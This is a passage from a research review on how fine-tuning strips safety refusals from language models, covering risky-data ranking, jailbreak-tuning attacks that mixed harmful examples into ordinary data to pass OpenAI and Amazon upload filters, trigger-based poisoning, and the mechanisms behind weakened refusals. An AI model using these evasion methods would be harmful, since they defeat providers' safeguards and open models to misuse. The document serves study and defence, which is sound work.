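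Part of the disagreement may come from the ranking methods. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that some of them favour short answers for mathematical reasons unrelated to safety. To test whether the rankings were also accurate between the extremes, they divided each one into five groups from riskiest to safest, trained a model on 1,000 examples from each group, and checked whether harmful answers fell steadily from one group to the next. Five existing methods, each tried on three models and two datasets, produced a steady fall in only 2 of 30 cases. With Llama 2 and Dolly, the method behind the finding about point-by-point answers produced a harmful answer rate of 1.27% for its riskiest group and 15.82% for the middle one. The researchers' own method produced a steady fall in 10 of 12 cases. They had an interest in that outcome, but the other methods' failures are too frequent to dismiss.

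The type of task is probably the most useful of the visible signs, since checking it needs no special tools and the pattern held across three models. A file full of open-ended advice is more worrying than one that teaches a model to sort invoices. The evidence comes from one dataset, though, and the task type is good only for deciding which files to examine more closely.

Checking content also catches some damaging examples, because ordinary datasets contain some harmful text. One of the riskiest Dolly examples in *DataShield* explains how to fool a parent into thinking a child is ill. Zhang and colleagues ranked Dolly with Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Training on the 1,000 examples it rated worst gave a HarmBench score of 84.5%, almost as high as with their own ranking. But the 1,000 it rated safest still gave 54.5%, more than a random selection. On Alpaca,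 its worst-rated examples were only slightly more damaging than random ones. A content check can therefore identify some damaging examples, but passing it is weak evidence that an example is safe to train on.

Reddy and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale. They trained small open-weight models on Tulu 3 after removing 20% of the data, chosen either by its estimated effect on the model or by an AI judge's rating of its content. They then attacked the models by adding optimised text to harmful requests. For Qwen3-1.7B, the attack succeeded 47.7% of the time after training on the full data, 47.3% after removal by the judge's ratings and 37% after removal by estimated effect. The ranking was the same for two other models. These results are for requests with the attack text added, so they don't show how often the models would answer harmful requests without it.

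The benefit of removing the riskiest fifth of the training examples varies widely. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on HEx-PHI, it cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful-response rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca from 51.38% to 11.03%, almost the level of the original model. For Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on Dolly, the rate fell from 59.66% to 17.93%, still more than double the original 7.93%. On DirectHarm4, a set of requests chosen because fine-tuned models tend to fail on them, the same Llama model remained at 47%, compared with 11% before fine-tuning. Li, Li and colleagues conclude from their own work that filtering data cannot fully prevent refusals from weakening.

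These methods need little enough compute that a provider could easily run them. Reddy and colleagues processed all of Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight GPUs. A customer can't run them on a closed model, because they need access to the model's weights, but scores from an open-weight model might carry over. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that rankings computed on Llama-3.1-8B still put examples in the right order for Qwen3-8B, and that rankings from Qwen3-8B worked for a version four times its size. They did not try this on a commercial model, so for now a customer who screens a file this way is assuming that the two models are similar, which only the provider could confirm.

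## Jailbreak-tuning

Jailbreak-tuning relies on some examples that plainly break the provider's rules, unlike attacks that use only borderline or ordinary data. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues nevertheless got files containing such examples past OpenAI's and Amazon's checks, and the resulting models answered nearly any harmful request.

A jailbreak prompt is text that a user adds to a harmful request to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse. The jailbreak prompts in this study had limited effect on models that nobody had fine-tuned. In jailbreak-tuning, the attacker trains the model to comply with harmful requests that contain one particular jailbreak prompt. The training file pairs such requests with compliant answers. The attacker then adds the same prompt to new harmful requests. The researchers hid the small share of harmful examples among ordinary data so that the provider would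 accept the file.

### The 2024 precursor

Jailbreak-tuning came out of a broader study, *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, in which Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) studied how a little harmful data in a training file affects models of different sizes. According to their announcement, *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* (2024), they thought of the method one morning and had it working on GPT-4o by the evening.

Before training, GPT-4o refused 94% of the harmful requests even with the jailbreak prompt attached. After training, it refused about 4%. OpenAI's filter rejected a file of only harmful examples but accepted one that mixed harmful examples with ordinary data.

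This result can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the harmful data, because OpenAI blocked the GPT-4o jobs that used harmful examples without the prompt. On GPT-4, where the comparison was possible, adding the prompt lowered the refusal rate by a further 40 to 60 percentage points.

*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, February 2025) extended the attack to other companies' models, testing GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an open-weight model from DeepSeek. All four had StrongREJECT scores of at most 0.06 before fine-tuning and above 0.8 afterwards. These results demonstrated the attack, but it remained unclear which prompts worked best or how much each part of the attack contributed.

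### The 2025 experiments

Murphy and colleagues designed their main study to answer those questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the smaller "mini" version of each through OpenAI; Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash through Google; and Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon. They also ran a few tests on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which cost too much for the full set of tests. OpenAI and Amazon screened the training data, but Google did not.

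The researchers compared four kinds of text that an attacker might add to a request:

| Kind of addition | What it does | Versions tested |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe | 3 |
| Mismatched generalisation | Asks for the answer in a cipher or a rare language, which safety training may not cover well | 6 |
| Style instruction | Asks for a harmless change in how the answer reads | 3 |
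| Trigger | Adds text that by itself gives the model no reason to comply | 3 |

The researchers then tested ten combinations of training method and prompt. Six came from testing both untouched models and models trained on plain harmful examples, using prompts with no addition, with competing objectives and with mismatched generalisation. The other four used jailbreak-tuned models, with the same addition in the training file and the test requests.

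Each test used the 60 StrongREJECT requests, which cover six categories of harm, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A training job on a commercial service cost about $50 on average and took between one and a half and four hours. Jailbreak-tuning GPT-4.1 took less than an hour in total, including ten minutes of the researchers' own work.

Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives scored highest on nearly every model, and no other method came consistently close to the maximum. Its scores reached 0.8 or more. The researchers also tried several of the strongest published prompt attacks on models that had not been fine-tuned. Those attacks scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the rest.

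With only 60 requests, the exact ranking is less certain on some models than others. The researchers could say with 95% confidence that competing objectives was the most effective method on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but only that it was in the top two on Claude 3 Haiku and the top three on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The most informative comparison is with models that were trained on harmful data without the jailbreak prompt and were given the prompt only during testing. These models showed only part of the effect of full jailbreak-tuning. If training only weakened refusals in general and the prompt then overcame what was left, the two approaches should have had about the same effect, so the model seems to learn something about the prompt itself. The comparison excludes Claude because Amazon's filter rejected the harmful data when it came without a jailbreak prompt.

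Models trained on ciphers and rare languages often complied, but their scores were lower than their refusal rates would suggest, probably because the answers were poor. The researchers warn that this protection may fade as models become more fluent in these ciphers and languages.

The study also compares jailbreak-tuning with an attack that Danny Halawi and colleagues published in 2024. Halawi's group first taught GPT-4 a cipher over several rounds of training, then supplied the harmful examples in that cipher so that a filter could not read them. The jailbreak-tuned GPT-4 was significantly more harmful than either version of the cipher attack, but its training data was easier to detect because the harmful examples were in plain text. A provider that improves its filter may therefore push attackers towards less harmful methods that are harder to detect.

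### How large the advantage is on open-weight models

Murphy and colleagues could vary the amount of harmful data, the learning rate and the number of epochs on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Every attack had little effect when all three were low and close to the maximum effect when all three were high. Competing-objectives attacks were clearly more effective than the others only at intermediate values. In this setting, as few as ten harmful examples could remove almost all refusals.

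*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up that attacked 21 open-weight models, supports the same conclusion. For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Competing objectives had the highest harmfulness score on 14 of the 21 models. Its average of 0.84 was barely above the averages for plain harmful data, which were 0.82 with all the weights trained and 0.81 with low-rank adaptation.

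The margin was probably small because these attackers faced no filter. They trained on harmful examples alone and could search for the best settings, so a jailbreak prompt could add little. A customer of a commercial service must keep the harmful part of the training data small and can change few settings, so the prompt makes much more difference. The two studies share some researchers, so the second is not a fully independent check.

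### Triggers that make the attack stronger

Murphy and colleagues found that a trigger can make a model's harmful behaviour worse as well as hiding it. Security researchers usually focus on the hiding, where the model behaves well until the trigger appears. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after training on plain harmful data, and 0.7 or more when the harmful examples and the test requests also carried an innocent style instruction. The instruction has nothing to do with safety and doesn't work as a jailbreak on a model without this training.

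The difference is too large to be due to chance in which requests were tested. An average of 60 scores between 0 and 1 has a standard error of at most about 0.065, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of at most about 0.09. The observed gap is roughly four times that, and well above the 9-point gap between seeds that Fraser and colleagues reported.

More limited tests on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the same tendency. Murphy and colleagues also see a parallel in work by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, and that the effect was far greater with a trigger.

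This effect was inconsistent on Llama and Qwen, and Murphy and colleagues suspect that it depends on how strong the model is. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, triggers averaged 0.79 and style instructions 0.76, both slightly below plain harmful data. Those tests again used only harmful examples, so plain data was already close to its ceiling and a trigger had little room to help. The evidence supports only the claim that a trigger can make an attack more severe on some commercial models when harmful data is scarce. That still gives providers a second reason to care about triggers, besides the fact that a safety test without the trigger might miss the damage.

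### Does a prompt's strength predict the result of training?

Murphy and colleagues scored jailbreak prompts on models before and after fine-tuning them to comply with those prompts. Prompts that worked better before fine-tuning also tended to work better afterward. The pattern held when the researchers excluded prompts that had scored 0 before fine-tuning. This check matters because a score of 0 doesn't distinguish a prompt that almost worked from one that never could.

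If the link is real, it would save defenders a lot of work. Training one model on each of the study's 15 additions would cost about $750 at $50 a job, while testing all 15 on the original model takes only 900 requests. A provider could search for the strongest prompts this way and train the model to resist them before offering it for fine-tuning. Murphy and colleagues propose this but did not test it, and they note that an attacker could use the same shortcut.

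They also caution that the correlation rests on few data points. Most prompts had little effect on models that had not been fine-tuned, so the results cluster at the low end, and the few prompts that worked well on those models largely determine the trend.

Part of the correlation may come from answer quality rather than refusals. A cipher that garbles the answer will lower its StrongREJECT score both before and after training, which would produce a correlation even if the prompt's ability to overcome refusals had no effect on the result.

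Triggers and style instructions are a more practical problem for this method. They have almost no effect on a model before fine-tuning, but some of them led to high scores afterward. A search among prompts that already work would miss them, so a provider could use such a search to decide which weaknesses to fix first, but not to conclude that a model is safe to fine-tune.

### Newer and larger models

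Several newer models were more vulnerable than older ones. The most detailed comparison is between Gemini models, because Google did not screen training data and the researchers could train on a file of harmful examples alone. Compared with the mixed file, this raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash by around 0.5 but that of 2.0 Flash by only 0.1 to 0.2, probably because the mixed file had already removed most of the newer model's refusals. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also the most vulnerable model to published prompt attacks without any training, so its refusals may have been weaker from the start.

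Model size is another possible cause. Bowen and colleagues trained 23 open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Larger models generally learned harmful behaviour faster from the same files. The Gemma 2 series showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because its smallest model was unusually vulnerable. The general trend may exist only because larger models tend to learn more from each example of any kind, though their safety training could also be easier to undo.

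Model size seems to matter less once an attacker has tried many settings. Under competing objectives, Hossain and colleagues measured scores of 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.89 for Qwen3-8B, which has a quarter of the parameters. Plain harmful data did produce higher scores in larger models, with Llama-3-70B reaching 0.93 and Llama-3-8B 0.83.

A higher score does not always mean weaker refusals. Hossain and colleagues compared small Llama 3 models with and without instruction tuning. After the attacks, both groups refused about as often, but the instruction-tuned models scored higher, apparently because their answers were better. Some of the apparent vulnerability of newer commercial models may likewise reflect better answers, although a better answer is still more dangerous when it goes to someone who wants help with a crime.

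### What the scores leave out

To see whether the attack reduced general ability, Murphy and colleagues tested the OpenAI models on 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject. GPT-4.1 mini did worse after every kind of fine-tuning. The other three models scored about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before, and jailbreak-tuning never lowered scores more than fine-tuning on plain harmful data did. A test of 570 questions could easily miss a drop of two or three points, but not one as large as Yoon and colleagues saw in some models after identity-shifting training.

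MMLU is only a proxy for harmful ability, and StrongREJECT doesn't make up for this because its judge doesn't check whether an answer is correct or complete. In their February 2025 report, Murphy and colleagues describe a version of the DeepSeek model that scored above 0.93 and refused only 1.7% of requests. When they read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning altogether and that the quality had dropped sharply. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues limited how much ability a model could lose. When they removed the limit and maximised only harmfulness, Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%.

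The harmful examples in the main experiments all came from one dataset. Every test consisted of questions and answers, so the results may not carry over to agents, which carry out tasks instead of describing them. The researchers also tested each kind of prompt separately, so a combination could be more effective than anything they measured.

The researchers cannot fully explain why adding a jailbreak prompt has such a large effect. Their working hypothesis in February 2025 was that the prompt concentrates training on one weak point, whereas plain harmful data spreads the same amount of training across all of the model's refusals. This fits the finding that jailbreak-tuning has its clearest advantage when data and training are limited. It explains the triggers' effect less well, because a meaningless string of words does not correspond to any obvious weak point. The full paper later listed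 the cause as an open question.

### Responses and later use

Murphy and colleagues told some of the affected companies about their findings before publishing. They also report that the attacks of 2023 no longer worked on current services, so the providers had evidently improved their defences, though unevenly. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, about six months after the GPT-4o attack was announced, and the new model was vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Yoon and colleagues found that OpenAI's service still accepted identity-shifting data a year later.

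According to the February 2025 report, a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped these attacks on the closed models. This is a judgement rather than a test result, and the report predicts that more sophisticated attacks would get around such a filter. More broadly, it recommends assessing any model open to fine-tuning as though it would refuse nothing.

Other researchers have since used jailbreak-tuning in their own work. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of whether models will try to persuade people on harmful topics, applied a modified version to GPT-4o. The original model refused 10% to 40% of the time, depending on the type of harmful topic. The tuned model refused 0% to 3% of the time, even on subjects such as torture and mass murder. The training made almost no difference on harmless topics, because GPT-4o was already willing to try to persuade people on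 those.

The value of the attack depends on how much the original model refuses. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that a jailbreak-tuned GPT-4o increased people's belief in conspiracy theories. The researchers repeated the experiment with the ordinary GPT-4o and 814 participants, expecting its safeguards to interfere. The ordinary model argued for the conspiracy as readily as the tuned one, doing so in 97% of the conversations where it was asked to, so an attacker would have had no reason to pay for fine-tuning for that task.

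## Why harmless-looking data can remove refusals

Openly harmful training data removes refusals because the training objective rewards the compliant answers in the file. It is less obvious why training on harmless tasks should change how a model responds to a request for malware. The best-supported explanation is that safety training acts mostly on the first few words of an answer, so any data that changes how answers begin can weaken refusals. This explains much of the evidence, but some results don't fit.

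### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) set out this account in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and tested it on open-weight models. They found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to the HEx-PHI requests with one of two stock phrases. To test how much the opening mattered, they forced base models, which have had no safety training, to start each answer with a refusal phrase. Depending on the phrase, the harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for the Llama-2-7B base model, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma-7B. The base models had learned from ordinary text that people seldom help after saying they can't.

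Safety training can make a model look safe just by making refusal phrases more likely at the start of its answers. To test whether this happens in practice, researchers compared the token probabilities of safety-trained and base models at each position in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones.

The same habit of continuing works against safety once an answer has begun with agreement. A model chooses each token in light of the request and everything it has already written, so the probability of a particular harmful answer is a product:

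$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here *x* is the request, *h*₁ is the first token of the harmful answer and *h*₍>₁₎ is the rest. If the first factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.9, the harmful answer appears less than once in 1,000 tries. If fine-tuning raises the first factor to 0.8, the probability becomes 0.72, even though the second factor is still 0.9.

Qi, Panda and colleagues measured something close to the second factor by giving Llama-2-7B-Chat the opening tokens of a harmful answer and letting it continue. The attack success rate rose from near zero to 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with forty. The first few tokens had the largest effect. But even with forty tokens, the model avoided a harmful answer in more than 40% of cases, so its safety training had some effect beyond the first words.

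The researchers trace the weakness to how providers train refusals. People who write example answers don't naturally write ones that start to help with a crime and then stop. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers. Once nearly all of those open with a refusal, there are few harmful continuations left to penalise.

### How ordinary data reaches the opening

Fine-tuning quickly changes how a model begins its responses. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 openly harmful examples, the loss and its gradients were largest on the first few tokens of the response. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates.

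The researchers saw a similar pattern with two ordinary datasets, one for turning questions into database queries and one for summarising chats. Chat models often open with a friendly phrase, whereas the answers in these datasets go straight to the point. Training a model to drop the friendly opening takes large changes to its weights, and the researchers suspect that these changes also disturb the openings the model uses to refuse.

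After ten updates, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 13.6% with the query data and to 22.1% with the summaries. After more than 600 updates, it was only a little higher, at 14.9% and 25.5%, so almost nine-tenths of the increase came in the first ten. When the researchers made the first ten updates gentler, the final rate for the summaries fell from 23.4% to 3.8%, but the rate for openly harmful data stayed at about 89%. Some of the harm from ordinary data may therefore be a side effect of abrupt early training, while training on harmful data keeps reinforcing compliance throughout.

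### Splitting the probability in two

Kazdan and colleagues turned the first-words account into an equation that can be checked. A harmful answer either follows an opening refusal or it doesn't, so

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm}\mid\text{refusal})\,P(\text{refusal}) + P(\text{harm}\mid\text{no refusal})\,P(\text{no refusal})$$

where every probability is for a model that has received a harmful request. If harmless-looking data works by changing the opening, it should lower P(refusal) and leave the two conditional rates almost alone.

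They estimated the conditional rates on Llama-3-8B by forcing the model to begin its response either with or without a refusal. The table's "predicted" column gives the attack success rate calculated from the equation using these estimates, and the "measured" column gives the rate when the opening was not forced.

| Training data | P(refusal) | P(harm given refusal) | P(harm given no refusal) | Predicted | Measured |
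|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 3.7% | 87.0% | 11% | 9% |
| Persona and prefix | 17.3% | 5.0% | 87.3% | 73% | 73% |
| Prefix alone | 13.0% | 3.0% | 86.3% | 75% | 56% |
| Openly harmful | 3.7% | 78.0% | 97.3% | 97% | 96% |

For the persona data, the sum is 0.05 × 0.173 + 0.873 × 0.827 = 0.73, which matches the measured value. Nearly all of the increase comes from the drop in refusals. If P(refusal) had fallen to 17.3% and both conditional rates had stayed at their original values, the result would still have been 73%.

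When the untouched model was made to start without a refusal, it gave a harmful answer 87% of the time, so the persona data could add almost nothing beyond removing the refusal. Openly harmful data must have changed more than the opening, because it made the model answer harmfully in 78% of cases even after a forced refusal.

For the prefix data, the equation predicts a rate of 0.03 × 0.13 + 0.863 × 0.87 = 75%, but the measured rate was 56%. With 300 requests, that 19-point gap is too large to be chance.

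The equation is a rule of probability, so the error must come from the numbers put into it. The researchers measured the conditional rates by forcing openings on the model, and these may not match the openings it generates on its own. To reach 56%, the model must have answered harmfully in only about 64% of the cases where it did not refuse, compared with 86.3% when the opening was forced. It may have produced its trained phrase of agreement and then given a harmless or evasive answer. The requests it did not refuse may also have been less likely to lead to a harmful answer.

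The exact match for the persona data could therefore be partly luck, since its conditional rates were estimated the same way. The broad pattern is better supported, because forcing the response to start with a refusal sharply reduced harmful answers on all three models that Kazdan and colleagues tested, after training on either kind of data. On Mistral-7B, however, the rate of harmful answers was still 17% with the persona data and 28% with the prefix alone.

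The same study includes another harmless-looking dataset that left the opening refusal in place and changed what followed, so the first-words account is incomplete.

### Identity-shifting and harmful data inside one model

In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied the internals of Llama-2-7b-Chat to see whether identity-shifting data and openly harmful data break refusals in the same way. They trained one copy on the ten identity-shifting examples from 2023 and another on ten openly harmful ones. Both copies had an average harmfulness score of about 4.5 out of 5, so differences between them were unlikely to come from one attack being stronger. The researchers then examined three steps in refusing: recognising a harmful request, opening with a refusal, and completing the refusal.

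The model processes text through 32 layers, each passing a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The researchers averaged the original model's activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages as a "direction" for harmfulness. If a request's activations lie far along that direction, the model probably represents the request as harmful. In the original model, this test separated harmful requests from harmless ones well from about the 14th layer onwards.

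It worked almost as well on the copy trained on identity-shifting data. On the copy trained on harmful data, it still worked in the middle layers but was much less accurate after about layer 19. Identity-shifting data therefore seems to leave the model's recognition of harm intact and change what the model does next. Identity-shifting data also moved the activations about as far for harmless requests as for harmful ones, which suggests a general change in how the model answers.

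Before a model picks the first token of its answer, it gives every candidate a score called a logit. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. Leong and colleagues looked at common first tokens whose logits had moved noticeably after fine-tuning. Identity-shifting data lowered the logits of tokens that begin refusals by an average of 3.9 and raised the logits of tokens that begin compliant answers by the same amount. For a typical pair of refusal and compliance tokens, the odds moved towards compliance by a factor of e^7.8, or about 2,400. Harmful data lowered the refusal logits by an average of 7.0 and raised the compliance logits by 4.1, which moved the odds by a factor of about 66,000.

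Both datasets changed the first word, as the first-words account requires, but harmful data suppressed refusals much more strongly, and it also made the model more likely to open its answers like a numbered list. This may partly explain why harmless lists were over-represented among the ordinary examples that do the most damage, since they train the model to begin answers the same way that step-by-step instructions for a crime begin. No experiment has tested that link.

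Leong and colleagues then forced both copies to begin their answers with a refusal of up to 50 tokens, and used a classifier to judge whether the rest was safe. With the longest openings, the copies still gave unsafe answers about half as often as they did with no forced opening. The copy trained on identity-shifting data generally gave more of them.

This conflicts with the results of Kazdan and colleagues, where a forced refusal cut harmful answers to 5% after persona training but left them at 78% after openly harmful training. The two studies' results differ in the size of the effect and in which data does more harm after a refusal. The studies used different models, judges and forced phrases, and Leong and colleagues trained repeatedly on ten examples, while Kazdan and colleagues made one pass over 5,000. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so the cause of the difference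 is unknown. A provider shouldn't assume that an opening refusal makes the rest of the answer safe, even when the training data contained only a persona and harmless tasks.

### Competing aims and forgetting

In 2023, Qi and colleagues offered two broader explanations for why ordinary data weakens refusals. The first is that helpfulness and safety compete. Providers train a model to balance them, and fine-tuning on examples that reward only helpfulness upsets that balance. The second is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites behaviour that the network learned earlier and that the new data doesn't reinforce.

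Some results fit the idea of competing aims well. Zhang and colleagues examined a model's activations on DirectHarm4 before and after harmless fine-tuning. The model still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but its tendency to comply had increased. Pelrine and colleagues damaged GPT-4 by fine-tuning it on acceptable answers to sensitive questions, which also fits.

The book passages fit that explanation less well, since they contained no requests and made GPT-4 less helpful, yet still weakened its refusals. Forgetting is a more natural explanation for this result. It would also explain why mixing refusals into the training data helps, since the model is still being trained to refuse.

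Neither explanation is precise enough to predict much. Competing aims doesn't explain why examples of database queries should weaken refusals within ten updates, and forgetting leaves unclear why refusals should disappear while most other abilities survive. Both are compatible with the first-words account, which also offers a reason for the speed, since refusals depend heavily on a few tokens that almost any new dataset will change.

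### A thin layer over unchanged abilities

Qi and colleagues also remarked that safety training seems to make only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. On this view, it adds a thin layer of behaviour and leaves the underlying abilities unchanged. The first-words account is a more specific version of this view, in which the layer is thin because it covers only the start of the answer. Providers may use thousands or millions of examples to train refusals, but five updates on ten harmful examples removed half of Llama 2's refusals.

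Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three open-weight models and found that one direction in the activations represents whether a request is harmful and a different one represents whether to refuse it. To show that the two directions have different effects, they asked the models whether various harmless requests could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction generally did not.

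They then fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the activations that mark a request as harmful hardly changed. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation between harmfulness and refusal in five model families, with the two directions furthest apart in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

Zhao and colleagues report that the model's recognition of harmful requests stayed stable. This is hard to reconcile with Leong and colleagues' finding that late layers lost that recognition after harmful training. The difference may come partly from where they measured. Zhao and colleagues measured mainly at the end of the user's request, while Leong and colleagues measured at the end of the whole input, which Zhao and colleagues found reflects the decision to refuse. But this can't fully explain the difference, because Zhao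 and colleagues also saw little change in the refusal signal. The evidence on harmless-looking data is more consistent, since neither Leong and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues found that it destroyed recognition.

If fine-tuning only uncovers abilities that were there all along, then removing those abilities should leave it less to uncover. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested this by pruning, or deleting, the weights that models rely on to produce harmful answers. The researchers then trained the pruned and original models on Dolly and compared their StrongREJECT scores:

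| Model | Original, after Dolly | Pruned, after Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.300 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.204 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.224 | 0.153 |

The result for Llama strongly supports the thin-layer view. The benefit shrinks in the larger Qwen models, and for the 32-billion-parameter model the gap isn't much larger than the reported margins of error. Harmful abilities may be harder to isolate in larger models, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

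The thin-layer view explains why a model can stay capable after an attacker removes its refusals, but it doesn't explain as well which harmless data will remove them.

### A change of persona

Identity-shifting data suggests that fine-tuning may also remove refusals by changing which character the model plays. A base model can continue text in the voice of almost anyone, and later training makes it answer as a helpful assistant that refuses harmful requests. If fine-tuning moves the model away from that character, it might stop refusing them.

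Researchers can now look for such characters inside a model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual tool, a persona vector, which is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), these vectors change the most early in pretraining. Fine-tuning can therefore strengthen an existing character and doesn't need to create a new one.

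In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play up to 275 roles and compared the resulting activations. The activations differed mainly in how closely the role resembled the default assistant. Consultants and reviewers were towards the assistant end of this axis, and ghosts and bards were towards the other. When the researchers pushed a model away from the assistant end, it took on other identities more readily. They conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the assistant character, which makes it plausible that fine-tuning on a small dataset could shift a model away from it. However, they studied prompts and long conversations, and did not show that fine-tuning on harmless data causes such a shift.

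Fine-tuning on bad data seems to shift a model's persona. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied models that gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after narrow training, for example on insecure code. They compared the models' activations before and after training and found several features tied to badly behaved characters. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misbehaviour most strongly.

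In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that training four open-weight models on bad data strengthened features linked to jailbreak personas and deception, and weakened features linked to the assistant's identity. When the researchers strengthened single features by hand, well-behaved models misbehaved in up to 62% of cases. They could also reverse the effect. This is good evidence that personas can cause harmful behaviour, but it provides little evidence about data that contains nothing bad.

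*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested both harmless and harmful training data. Two Qwen models answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing assigned characters. Training on good medical advice reduced robustness, a measure of how consistently they answered in character, by 26% in both models, compared with 38% to 47% for harmful datasets. Harmless training can therefore disturb how a model plays a character. Its effect also differed in kind from that of the harmful datasets, because it made answers depend less on the assigned character rather than more. The questionnaire did not measure refusals.

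The behavioural evidence on identity-shifting data is mixed. Adding a persona strengthened the attack on some models but not all, and refusals can fall substantially without one.

The persona and first-words explanations could both be true, because a model playing an obedient character would also begin its answers differently. If identity-shifting training only removes a model's opening refusals, the model should still answer innocent questions normally. A model that has taken on a malicious character might give harmful answers that nobody asked for, as the models trained on insecure code did, and a change in the first few words would not easily explain this. Normal answers would not rule out a change of persona, because an obedient character is not necessarily malicious.

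## Screening the training data

A provider's first chance to stop these attacks comes when the customer uploads a training file. Harmless-looking data can also make a model stop refusing harmful requests, so a good check would predict how the file will change the model's behavior. The checks that OpenAI and Microsoft describe mostly look for harmful text.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft disclose

OpenAI lists 13 safety categories for testing the trained model, but gives no categories or threshold for screening the training file. The best public evidence of how it screens files is an error message that customers have copied to its forum, such as in *Fine-tuning blocked*. According to the message, OpenAI rejects a file if it contains "too many examples" that violate its policies, or if it is meant to make the model produce outputs that would violate them. The first ground implies that OpenAI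 judges examples individually and tolerates some violations. The second could apply to a file with no harmful examples, which may be why the service rejected one of the harmless-looking datasets that Yoon and colleagues submitted in 2026.

Microsoft discloses more about its screening. It says its content filters grade violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high, but doesn't say which level causes a training job to fail. When a job fails, Microsoft tells the customer which types of harm caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a post on Microsoft's forum, includes an error message that also gave the number of offending lines, 70 for violence.

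Microsoft's four types of harm do not include fraud or malware, two of the four subjects on which Qi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals most. A file of openly harmful answers about fraud might therefore pass, unless Microsoft checks for more than it describes. Microsoft describes the check for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but it is unclear whether the check also covers other models that customers can fine-tune, including GPT-4.1 and open-weight models such as Llama 3.3.

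Screening requires the provider to inspect the customer's data, which may be private or commercially valuable. Microsoft says it runs the evaluation in a workspace reserved for that customer and keeps only the final verdict on the model.

### How well filters catch harmful examples

In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran several filters on 100 openly harmful training examples that they had checked by hand. They also tested the ten identity-shifting examples:

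| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmful answers flagged | Identity-shifting examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 17% | 21% | None |
| Perspective | 4% | 17% | None |
| Detoxify | 6% | 27% | None |
| GPT-4 judge | 100% (request and answer judged together) | 100% (request and answer judged together) | None |

Perspective and Detoxify score text for toxic language, such as insults and threats. A polite request for help with a crime contains neither, which probably explains why they flagged few of the examples. The check OpenAI applied to fine-tuning files flagged none of the 100 examples, and training on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 91.8%. The researchers suspect OpenAI had set this check more leniently than its public filter.

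The GPT-4 judge's result shows that a provider could already have recognised openly harmful data in 2023. A filter must also avoid flagging too many clean examples. The result doesn't show whether the judge would do so, and Souly and colleagues found that this judge tends to overstate harm.

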